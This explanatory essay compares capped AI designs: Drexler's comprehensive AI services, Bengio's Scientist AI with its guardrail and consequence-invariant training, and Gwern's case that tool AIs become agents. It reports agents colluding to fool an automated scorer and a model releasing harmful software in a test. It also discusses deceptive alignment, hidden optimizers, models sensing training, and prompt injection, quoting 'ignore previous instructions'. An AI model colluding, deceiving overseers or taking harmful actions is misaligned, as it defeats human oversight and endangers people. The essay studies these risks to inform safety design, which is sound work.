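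The basic unit is a service, which performs a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favorite example is translation. A superhuman translator might know a lot about law, engineering and history because that knowledge helps it translate, but its task ends when it delivers the text. Having money or staying switched on for another week would not help it do that task. Drexler concluded that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

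A collection of services is not general if people keep running into tasks that no service can perform. Drexler's solution was to treat creating a new service as another task. Someone describes what they need, and a development service either combines existing services or trains a new one. He called the result comprehensive because the collection as a whole can then learn to do almost anything, even though no single service can.

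The same approach applies to AI research. Researchers today define a problem, choose a range of possible solutions, decide how to measure success, search for a good solution and test it. Drexler expected AI to take over more and more of these jobs. Each improvement in the basic methods would make all the services better, including the ones that do research, so the technology would improve itself faster and faster without any program needing to rewrite its own code.

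He also distinguished learning from competence. A person usually learns by working, but developers can train a service and then use it a million times without changing it. They can collect experience from those uses, inspect it and decide what goes into the next version.

Drexler's account includes agents as "a class of service-providing products", so a company could still build a robot or a self-driving car. He denied that the system needed an agent at its center. A group of services also need not behave like one large agent, because its members may compete with or criticize one another and have no common goal.

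Comprehensive AI services would restrict AI less than a cap would. Drexler would allow bounded agents to act without approval, and he wanted basic AI research to run quickly while people guided and monitored it from outside. Each service might obey a ban on self-modification even as the whole collection rebuilt itself every month, so a regulator would have to decide whether the ban applied to individual services or to the collection.

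### Following one drug through the system

Suppose a health ministry wants a new drug for a lung disease. An autonomous agent could take the request and return years later with a medicine. The table shows how a system of services might do the same work. The example is hypothetical, but its later stages follow how countries already regulate drugs.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
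|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compare existing treatments and estimate unmet need | Which patients to help and which side effects would be tolerable |
| Target | Rank the proteins a drug might act on, while a separate service looks for errors | Which targets to pursue |
| Design | Propose molecules and predict their effects and toxicity | Which molecules to make |
| Missing skill | Train a new service to predict lung damage | Whether it tests well enough to use |
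| Laboratory | Direct robots to make and test the molecules within a fixed budget | Whether the results justify animal tests |
| Human trials | Draft the trial plan and watch the incoming data | Regulators and an ethics committee decide whether to begin, and patients whether to join |
| Approval | Analyze the results and prepare the application | The regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug |

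Services would do nearly all the intellectual work here. They might compare millions of molecules between two decisions without anyone checking, but each stage produces a result that people can examine or test. The ministry doesn't have to understand why a molecule works if the trials show that it does.

An agent would save the time that people spend reading reports and holding meetings. For a drug, that might be months out of several years, since patients need time to respond to treatment whoever runs the trial. An agent might also do harm that the staged system would catch, for example by choosing easier patients to improve its chance of success. Services can therefore replace an agent here with a modest delay.

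Other work has fewer natural stopping points. Defending a computer network against an attack may require hundreds of decisions in an hour, each depending on the last. People must either approve steps faster than they can think them through or hand the whole defense to one service with a great deal of autonomy.

Even in the drug example, the services influence what people choose. If a service narrows 5,000 possible targets to ten, the researchers will probably never see the other 4,990. Drexler's main protection was to have several different systems make proposals and others criticize them. He argued that collusion would be fragile if the systems had different knowledge and roles and the critics had no memory of earlier encounters.

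The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed what can happen without those conditions. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all had something to gain from fooling the same automated scorer. The incident shows that running many separate systems is not enough to prevent collusion. It doesn't refute Drexler, because he wanted critics whose role was to expose that kind of cheating.

### Would the parts add up to an agent?

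Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His first reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of the theory in mind, revise that impression as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the idea and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He added that an AI might well have internal parts, but that forcing them to communicate in ways people can follow would make it less capable.

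Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument from the history of deep learning. In vision and language, researchers had repeatedly got better results by training one system on the whole task than by combining separately designed parts. Shah agreed that structured services would come first, because they needed less computing power, but expected integrated systems to overtake them. Drexler thought a single agent only looked simpler, because a system that can do everything still needs mechanisms for doing everything, even if they are hidden inside one opaque box. He also thought his model allowed training on a whole task, provided the task was bounded.

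Shah separated two questions that people often treat as one: whether AI will consist of parts that people can inspect, and whether an opaque, integrated system will pursue long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about the first. Shah thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to focus on bounded tasks, but still worried that training might produce a system that internally pursued its own aims.

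The critics had a stronger case against the service that coordinates the others. Someone or something has to decide which services to use, in what order, and what to do when one fails. In the drug example people do this, and most stages take weeks. For faster or more complicated work, developers would want to automate the coordination. Ngo argued that such an overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and enough time to see long projects through. An overseer that also had a goal could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether tasks divide neatly.

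Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process once those people no longer improved the results. A business might combine its services into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion. They largely agreed about where a system of services could become an agent, but Drexler was more confident that people would have little reason to let one do so.

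In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered how services would handle problems with few past examples, such as defending a country against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense gained from thousands of other activities. Drexler replied that a system with broad knowledge that could reason across subjects and learn as it worked could still be a service. This answer is consistent, but it stretches the concept a long way from a translation program. Ngo similarly worried that "service" was becoming as vague as the "general intelligence" it was meant to replace.

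Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether a system can think without choosing what to look at next, as an agent does. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that it cannot do so efficiently. Alexander concluded that if services were less effective than agents, there would be pressure to build agents eventually.

Drexler did not deny that someone would build a dangerous agent, but he hoped that superhuman services would exist first and that responsible governments and companies would use them to prepare defenses. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to prepare, since someone could combine the services into an agent, or ask them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Dai suspected that Drexler was assuming that general agents needed a conceptual breakthrough and services did not.

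Dai also objected that people and AI together could be unsafe even when everyone meant well, because people would face unfamiliar choices faster than their judgment could adapt. This objection applies to tools as much as to services. Drexler had treated the human side of the problem mainly as a question of what people would choose to do with their new abilities. Shah suggested that other services could warn people about disruptive technologies and blind spots. Dai replied that such warnings would need something close to a general reasoner, which could also replace many of the narrower services.

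### The forecast seven years later

In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his own report. He thought its general picture of AI development had held up quite well, though he admitted that language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but one model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this general ability had made specialization easier, since developers could adapt the model to each job with further training or a suitable prompt.

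He also conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build as a single system, though he did not consider it refuted. General agents now seemed to him easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them even though he still saw no good reason to prefer them. This supports Dai's objection, because if agents are easier to build, there is less time to prepare defenses.

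The table compares the main expectations of the 2019 report with the situation in late 2026.

| Expectation | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different systems would provide different services | Mostly wrong. A few general models do most of the work |
| Each system would work on a bounded task | Partly right. Users start separate runs for separate jobs, but some last many hours |
| Learning would be separate from use | Mostly right. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, though it can use notes from earlier work |
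| AI would speed up AI research without one system rewriting itself | Right so far about the form |
| Unified agents would offer no compelling value | Wrong about demand. Companies are building and buying agents in large numbers |

Some of the critics' reasoning has dated too. Ngo thought the first strongly superhuman AI would most likely be an agent with open-ended goals, partly because people had become intelligent by interacting with the world. He noted that many machine learning researchers expected to reach superhuman AI similarly, by training agents in simulated worlds. Language models instead acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting text. Drexler noted in 2023 that this had strengthened his distinction between learning and acting. But reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, so the leading models are no longer trained by prediction alone.

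Drexler's forecast looks more accurate if we count running copies instead of models. One copy of Anthropic's Claude may be translating a contract for one customer while another repairs a program for a different customer, and neither normally has information about the other's work. Each copy has its own instructions, tools and limits, and most stop when the job is done. For customers, this is close to a market in services.

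But a service built on a general model is now limited mostly by what it is permitted to do. Alexander explained Drexler's original idea by saying that a campaign-running service could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet. Such a system would be safe partly because it couldn't do anything else. A general model that is translating a contract could also plan a campaign or attack a computer network if someone changed its instructions and gave it the right tools.

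Copies of the same model may also share flaws, so a copy checking another's work may overlook the same mistake. This weakens the protection Drexler hoped to get from independent critics. A company can reduce the danger by using models from different developers, although those models may still have learned from much of the same text.

For a task like the lung drug, people could still use general models as Drexler proposed. They could give each copy one stage of the work, test what it produced and decide for themselves whether to continue. The arrangement would last only as long as the people who controlled the prompts, tools and time limits wanted to keep it.

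## How would Scientist AI predict without pursuing goals?

Scientist AI is meant to be safe because of how its developers train it, not because of limits on its prompts and tools. Its training would give it no preference about what happens in the world.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors first described Scientist AI in 2025 as a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which answers questions. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues made the design more precise and centered it on the Predictor. They set out requirements for the Predictor's data and training, and proved a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous system.

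In the newer design, software first rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. The Predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements, helped by an Explainer that proposes hidden causes. A guardrail checks each answer and withholds any that seem too dangerous.

### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models can pick up people's goals by imitating their writing. To avoid this, Scientist AI's data would record who said what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating on a particular date that its product is safe. The dataset would record that the company said this, and the Predictor would have to work out separately whether the product is safe.

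Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. It sorts every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, along with where and when. Most ordinary text, including greetings and opinions, is a communication act. Recording "Hello!" as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" turns it into a statement that is either true or false. Similarly, the system can learn that someone called torture wrong without its designers having to decide whether moral claims can be true.

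Contextualization might also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI will read. The Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as an order. But an attacker might corrupt the contextualizing software, and the design has no worked-out defense against that.

The software is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list what it must do but do not provide an algorithm. Some records will be hard to sort. For example, a table of temperatures in a journal article could count as a set of measurements or as a claim by the scientists who published it. If the software labels too much as fact, the Predictor will treat other people's errors as certain, and if it labels too little, the Predictor will have few facts to learn from directly. Developers would probably need an existing language model to sort so many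 documents, and that model would also make mistakes.

The Predictor must learn only from contextualized data, so its developers could not build it from an existing language model, which has already learned from raw text. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting from an existing model only for experiments.

### From evidence to probabilities

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would hold after considering all the evidence. The reasoner starts with a prior, its probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It then raises the probability of hypotheses that made the evidence likely and lowers that of the others.

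Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's product had a 70 percent chance of being safe before anyone said anything about it. Companies with safe products say so 95 percent of the time, and companies with unsafe products say so 80 percent of the time. Once the company has called its product safe, the probability that it is safe becomes

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73

The company's statement has little effect on the probability that the product is safe, because the company would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was safe. If the product then passes an independent laboratory test that 90 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to about 93 percent. A system that had recorded the company's claim as a fact would have started at 100 percent, and the test result could not have changed its estimate.

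The full posterior covers too many statements for any computer to calculate it exactly, so the Predictor, a neural network, approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what anyone would do with the answer. An honest posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

They also want the Predictor to avoid assigning a high probability to a statement when the posterior does not. By one version of their standard, it fails if it gives a statement more than a 95 percent chance when the posterior gives it less than 90 percent. They prove that such failures become very rare as computing power grows, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's probabilities get ever closer to the posterior's on the kinds of questions people ask. Whether a real network's would do so is much of what needs testing. Even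 if they did, the network could be overconfident about unusual questions.

A quick answer from the network may also be inconsistent with its other answers. For harder questions, the Explainer proposes hidden causes and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. For example, someone might ask whether more than 100 customers will report burns from the product next year. The Explainer might propose that the product contains a corrosive solvent. Suppose the Predictor gives this a 30 percent chance, and puts the chance of that many reports at 50 percent with the solvent and 5 percent without it. Its answer is then

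0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, or 18.5 percent

The real system would average over several sets of possible causes. It could also show them to the user, who could have the product tested for the solvent.

The Explainer is also used during training, where it must include "X is true" among the possible causes whenever a record shows that someone claimed X. This trains the Predictor to estimate the truth of claims that nobody has measured directly. Bengio and colleagues expect that facts will usually be the best explanations, because one fact can account for many separate claims. For example, a bridge collapse would explain why newspapers in a dozen languages reported one.

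But a shared mistake can also explain many claims. For centuries, European physicians wrote that bloodletting cured fevers, and their belief in the treatment explains their books at least as well as its actually working would. The Predictor would need enough real measurements to tell these explanations apart. The design assumes a preference for facts, which experiments have to check, for example by comparing the Predictor's answers about whether X is true with its answers about whether people say X is true.

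### Withholding dangerous answers

Even an accurate answer can do harm, so before releasing one, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a particular harm would be with and without the answer's release. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the software withholds it.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The rule is to withhold an answer if

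log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ threshold

This rule allows much smaller increases in the probability of a rare harm than of a common one. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000 increases the log-odds by 4.6, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 10 to 11 percent increases them by only 0.11, so the guardrail releases it, although it adds about 100 times as much probability of harm. Designers would need a much lower threshold for harms that are already common.

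Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people have to specify which harm the guardrail checks for, and that choosing well is very difficult. They also assume that giving no answer is the safe default, which may not be true if, for example, a doctor needs to know how to treat an overdose.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09, so that each passes a threshold of 0.1. If the effects simply add, the total increase is 9, which makes the odds of harm about 8,000 times higher. The safety argument therefore also has to assume that the total risk from even a perfect Predictor would stay acceptable over the whole time people used it. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but they leave the details for later work.

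The guardrail would check other companies' agents in much the same way. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent is about to install a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. Ordinary code compares these estimates with limits people have set, then allows the patch, blocks it or refers it to a person.

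### Training that ignores consequences

The design's central rule is that no training update may depend on the effects of the Predictor's released answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. Reinforcement learning, which developers normally use to train obedient agents, instead updates a model based on the effects of its outputs.

A developer can easily break the rule by accident. Suppose a company publishes forecasts from two versions of an economic model for a year, then, as ordinary quality control, keeps the version that was right more often. A gloomy forecast can frighten investors and help cause a recession, so the company may be choosing the version that moved the market more. The rule forbids this kind of selection. It also forbids rewarding a Predictor for good effects, such as preventing accidents, because that would still train it to influence what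 happens.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of publishing its own answers. Training penalizes it for departing from the posterior, but not for what happens after people read its forecast.

Developers may also train a later version on records of what happened after an earlier one was released, as long as they treat these records as ordinary observations. But they may not choose future Predictors by the results of using earlier ones. A commercial developer might find this rule hard to follow. If a company drops a version because its public forecasts were embarrassing, it has selected a Predictor by its consequences, even if it used no training code to do so. Customers do something similar when they switch to a competitor.

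Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. When future outcomes are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails on an untossed coin, training must treat a Predictor the same as its counterpart with those outcomes swapped.

Bengio and colleagues show what this symmetry prevents with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where each published forecast influences the direction. If a Predictor with the symmetry pushes the number one way at some point, it must push equally hard the other way at the mirror-image point across zero. It therefore cannot steer the number toward +5 from every starting point, but it could steer it toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The mathematical condition rules out only some kinds of steering, and it is difficult to check from a model's answers. The researchers have not yet worked out exactly how this condition relates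 to the plain-language rule.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than an agreed limit, compared with never answering at all. Their main result is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

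To define these terms, they group possible Predictors into bands of about equal loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior.

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, when the networks are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Within any band, training can raise the dangerous fraction to at most C_bad × R_shell. A trained Predictor must be in one of the bands, so the overall probability that it is dangerous cannot exceed this bound. The table shows invented values.

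| R_shell | C_bad | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 1 | One in a trillion |
| One in a trillion | 1 million | One in a million |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100 percent, so no protection |
| One in ten | 1 | One in ten |

The argument is simpler for a Predictor with unlimited computing power, which would match the posterior and so would be safe if the posterior was safe behind the guardrail. The bound matters because real training always stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly.

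The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had a probability of 0.01 and they were all independent, the chance of making every one would be 10^-20,000. They add that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

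The chance that a Predictor's mistakes add up to a harmful plan depends heavily on whether the mistakes are related. Suppose the plan needs 40 mistakes, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance of all 40 is 10^-40 if they are independent, but 0.1 if one shared cause produces all of them. Even if only one Predictor in 1,000 has a flaw that causes all 40, the overall chance is about one in 1,000.

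Neural networks use the same internal features to answer many different questions, so their errors often share a cause. A Predictor that understood "harm" too narrowly might make the same mistake every time the guardrail used it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a misunderstanding would usually cause contradictions, for example between answers to two wordings of the same question, and that training penalizes contradictions. Training should therefore catch crude misunderstandings, but it is less likely to catch one that is consistent across every wording.

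Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric argument. Suppose a Predictor's errors are spread at random over a million questions, of which 40 matter to a harmful plan. On average, those 40 would account for 0.004 percent of the total squared error. If the plan needed them to account for 1 percent, the chance of that would be below 10^-9,800 by their formula. But real errors are not spread at random, and they acknowledge that the protection could fail if the dangerous errors barely affected the loss.

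They argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training selects for dangerous Predictors. Training could favor them only if something that influences it, such as the slope of the loss, happened to correlate with danger. Researchers could test this by checking whether such features predict dangerous behavior among Predictors with similar loss.

Scientist AI compares most favorably with the obedient agent on this point. A similar bound would apply to an obedient agent, but rewarding results can make C_bad very large. If deceiving a grader earns a higher score, training makes deceptive models more common. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a reason to fool the automated scorer, and consequence-invariant training is meant to remove such reasons.

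Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that R_shell is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. Sampling random networks helps little, because almost all of them predict badly and the bands that matter contain the accurate ones. The theorem therefore identifies what researchers would need to establish, but it doesn't estimate the risk.

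"Dangerous" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. The definition measures risk by the posterior's own estimates, so a mistake caused by a lack of data does not count. The argument also excludes misuse and agents built on top of the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several Predictors would stay safe when they interact.

### Hidden optimizers and unspoken knowledge

A network trained for one purpose might develop an internal process that pursues a different goal. Such a hidden optimizer could predict accurately during training but give misleading answers later, even though training never rewarded them.

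Bengio and colleagues argue that misleading answers, whatever their source, would have to be wrong in a coordinated way to cause serious harm. They expect few Predictors to have such patterns. To help prevent such errors, training must give enough weight to the questions the guardrail will ask, so that mistakes on them increase the loss. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan. But the surrounding software may give it a history of earlier questions, which would weaken this protection.

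The reply is not fully convincing, because a hidden optimizer is a shared cause that makes coordinated mistakes likely. A single goal could produce all 40 mistakes in the earlier example and leave the other answers accurate. So how rare dangerous Predictors are depends partly on how often this kind of training would produce hidden optimizers, which nobody knows.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, were also unsure about the original proposal. They thought agency might emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems. Yet they concluded that Scientist AI would avoid deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share people's goals, because this kind of deception seems to require agency. That conclusion holds only if the design keeps agency out.

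A system may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. For example, the system might report that a safety test went well even though its internal state reflects that someone faked the test. Researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge."

The Explainer is a partial solution. It must state possible causes in ordinary language, and the Predictor's probabilities for those causes help determine the final answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer should therefore increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words, but argue that the safety bound still applies because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated mistakes. The argument is valid, but it again depends on those mistakes being rare.

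### Predictions that change what they predict

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published chance of a bank run is below 20 percent, and the real chance is then 5 percent. If the published chance is 20 percent or more, they panic and the real chance rises to 90 percent. A published forecast of either 5 percent or 90 percent would therefore be accurate.

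Bengio and colleagues deal with this by having the Predictor treat publication as an action whose effects it can forecast. A published probability q is consistent if

q = predicted probability of the event, given that q is published

When several values meet this condition, the surrounding software, rather than the Predictor, selects one using rules that people have written and can inspect. One such rule is to publish the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 5 percent.

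Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once published, because people react to it. Suppose drivers use a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is below 50 percent, and their traffic raises the real chance to 80 percent. When the published chance is 50 percent or more, they avoid the road and the real chance falls to 20 percent. The software would publish the forecast with the smallest error, about 50 percent, which is still off by 30 points.

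This approach removes the Predictor's reason to favor one future over another, but someone still has to write a rule for choosing which forecast to publish. Publishing a 5 percent chance of a bank run instead of 90 percent prevents the run, so the rule serves a goal even though the Predictor has none. The advantage is that people can read the rule and argue about it. If governments and markets relied heavily on such forecasts, the people who wrote the rule could have a great deal of power.

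### Why keep the agent?

A guardrail is a kind of filter, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful from harmless prompts or answers for every possible model. A guardrail could still work well for a particular model.

Under the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it checks. Ball and colleagues also ask, more practically, why people would keep the untrusted agent if the guardrail is equally capable and they trust it more.

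One reason to use Scientist AI with an untrusted agent is that other companies have already built agents that their customers want to use. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI's first job will be to check systems such as Claude and Gemini. Another reason is that carrying out tasks requires an agent, since the Predictor only estimates what would happen if someone did them. Developers could avoid the untrusted agent by adding software that turns the Predictor into an agent, but they would then lose much of the benefit of a cap.

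A guardrail is also more useful if it fails in different circumstances from the agent. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safety methods each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed at the same time, using ten would be no better than using one.

Dung and Mai examine seven conditions that could defeat a safety method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train obedient models, is vulnerable to five of them, including early deceptive alignment and tasks that are as hard to check as to perform. They judge that Scientist AI avoids four of those five, and they are unsure about the fifth, which is very high or suddenly increasing ability. They call their analysis exploratory, and it assumes that Scientist AI works roughly as its designers intend. If it does, it could add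 protection to an obedient agent because it shares few of that agent's weaknesses. The main disadvantage they see is that Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Running a guardrail as capable as the agent could also roughly double the cost, if it needs about as much computing power and checks every step. Companies could save money by checking only the consequential steps, but they would need a way to identify them.

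### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. The July 2026 safety paper is theoretical, and many of its assumptions still need testing on a trained Predictor.

One experiment on LawZero's research page used ordinary language models instead. The researchers took Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed their internal activity while they processed a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. They asked the models questions such as which sentence had been disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

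The researchers discuss whether this could let a model recognize that it is in training, whatever text it is reading. That matters for Scientist AI because a hidden optimizer could use such a signal to behave well until training ended. Contextualization would not remove the signal, since it changes only the text. But the experiment did not show that any model used the signal this way, and it did not test a Scientist AI Predictor.

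Be Giant puts LawZero's initial philanthropic funding at $40 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* puts it at US$30 million, which may be the same amount in a different currency, and mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

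The largest commitment came on September 16, 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. A year earlier, Dung and Mai had argued that public projects might be better placed than private companies to develop Scientist AI because they face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

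LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A guardrail would be easier to evaluate than the full safety argument, since testers could measure how many harmful actions it missed and how many harmless ones it blocked. Good results would show the Predictor was useful but would not rule out the kind of rare, coordinated failure the theorem is about.

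## Does superhuman ability require agency?

A capped system is much less useful if it can't match the agents that other companies build. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it never will. Part of the essay covers the economic pressure to remove slow human reviewers. The rest makes the more surprising claim that a system that can act will also think better, because learning and reasoning involve many decisions.

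### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Gwern finds these decisions at several levels. A neural network can concentrate on some parts of an input and spend longer on the hard ones. During training, something has to choose which examples come next and how much to adjust the network after each. Before that, someone has to design the network and collect the data. Gwern argues that at every level, a system that learns to make these choices well will beat one that follows a fixed rule.

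The main reason agency may help a system learn is that most data are redundant. A photo classifier trained on 99 dogs and one cat will learn to answer "dog", and a hundredth dog won't help. Records of expert behavior are missing something else. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records never include what happens after one. Some successes are also too rare to find by chance. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, but one that tries its best guess and then improves on it can eventually learn to.

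Only some of these choices involve agency of the kind that a cap would restrict.

| Choice | Example | Would a cap forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to direct computation | A translation model gives some words in a sentence more weight | No, this happens inside a single calculation |
| Which stored examples to train on | A program selects photos that confuse the classifier | No, if developers write the rule |
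| How to design the network | A search program tests thousands of designs | Only if the system redesigns itself |
| What new data to collect | A system orders its own laboratory tests | Yes, unless a person approves them |
| Which actions bring the most reward | A Go program plays millions of games against itself | Yes on the strict reading, because it learns to prefer winning |

Language models, even those trained only to predict text, already make the first kind of choice constantly. Gwern's argument therefore challenges the cap mainly because of the last two rows.

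Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,024 pressure settings at which a valve leaks. The valve also leaks at every higher setting, and she knows that it leaks at the top one. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test rules out half of the possibilities, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). If she tests settings in random order instead, she can't be sure of the answer until she has tried both the lowest setting that leaks and the one just below it, which takes about 683 tests on average.

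The gap between chosen and random tests widens as the number of settings grows. With about a million settings, she would need 20 chosen tests or roughly 700,000 random ones. Gwern cites the general result that, in toy problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

But the engineer could run the tests in rounds, each spread evenly over the settings still in doubt, and review the results between rounds instead of handing the whole job to a machine.

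| Rounds of tests | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

A single review between two rounds achieves about 95 percent of the possible saving. Gwern notes a similar pattern in queues, where people who join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues get nearly all the benefit of choosing among many. A little adaptation can therefore help a lot, which is encouraging for a system that needs human approval for every round.

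The savings are also usually smaller outside toy problems. For some more realistic experiments, Gwern cites possible gains of 50 percent or more over dividing the sample evenly, which is valuable but far smaller than the difference between 683 tests and ten.

### Is an agent never worse?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can decline to act and simply answer the question. It therefore does equally well where actions are useless and better where they help. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

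best score in A ≥ best score in T

This is true of the best strategy in each set, but training may not find it. Gwern acknowledges that an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also acknowledges that agents can take much more computing power to train.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent faces 100 kinds of question and must try acting 20 times on each kind to learn whether it helps. If the agent loses one point per try, it loses 2,000 points while learning. If acting then gains it five points per question on ten of the kinds, it must answer 400 more questions of those kinds to make up the loss. A popular commercial model would answer that many within minutes, but a system built for a rare problem, such as planning the response to a new pandemic, might never do so.

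The example also assumes that a wasted try loses only one point. When Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software during a test, it could have done nothing, but it had not learned to choose that option when the evidence supported it. The superset argument compares task scores, which don't measure harm to anyone outside the task.

Another weakness is that the argument compares an agent with a tool working alone. A tool can recommend a test, people can run it, and the tool can then use the result. Together, the tool and the people can follow nearly all the strategies an agent can, though more slowly. So Gwern has a strong case that a system with access to new information will beat one without it, but a weaker case that the AI must act as well as think.

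### How much of the work does prediction do?

In a 2023 reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people would build them, but disagreed about where their intelligence comes from. When a model learns to predict existing text, the right answer to each prediction is already in the data, so developers can train it on trillions of examples. A model that had to act and then wait for a reward could never get through so many. Barak compared the trained predictor to a forklift and said that turning it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent takes only a light adapter. He estimated that the predictor accounts for 99.9 percent of the computing.

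That figure is out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, observes that the later stages of training have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. These stages often consist of reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, along with carefully selected data. Computing power is only a rough guide to where ability comes from, but Barak used it as his measure, and it no longer supports his argument as clearly.

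Theory offers some support for his broader picture. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a general agent, which no real computer could run. It predicts the results of each possible action, then plans accordingly. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work showing that the predictor could in principle provide most of what an agent needs, with planning added around it. They consider it an open question how closely today's agents follow this design, and how far reinforcement learning instead teaches a model to make decisions internally.

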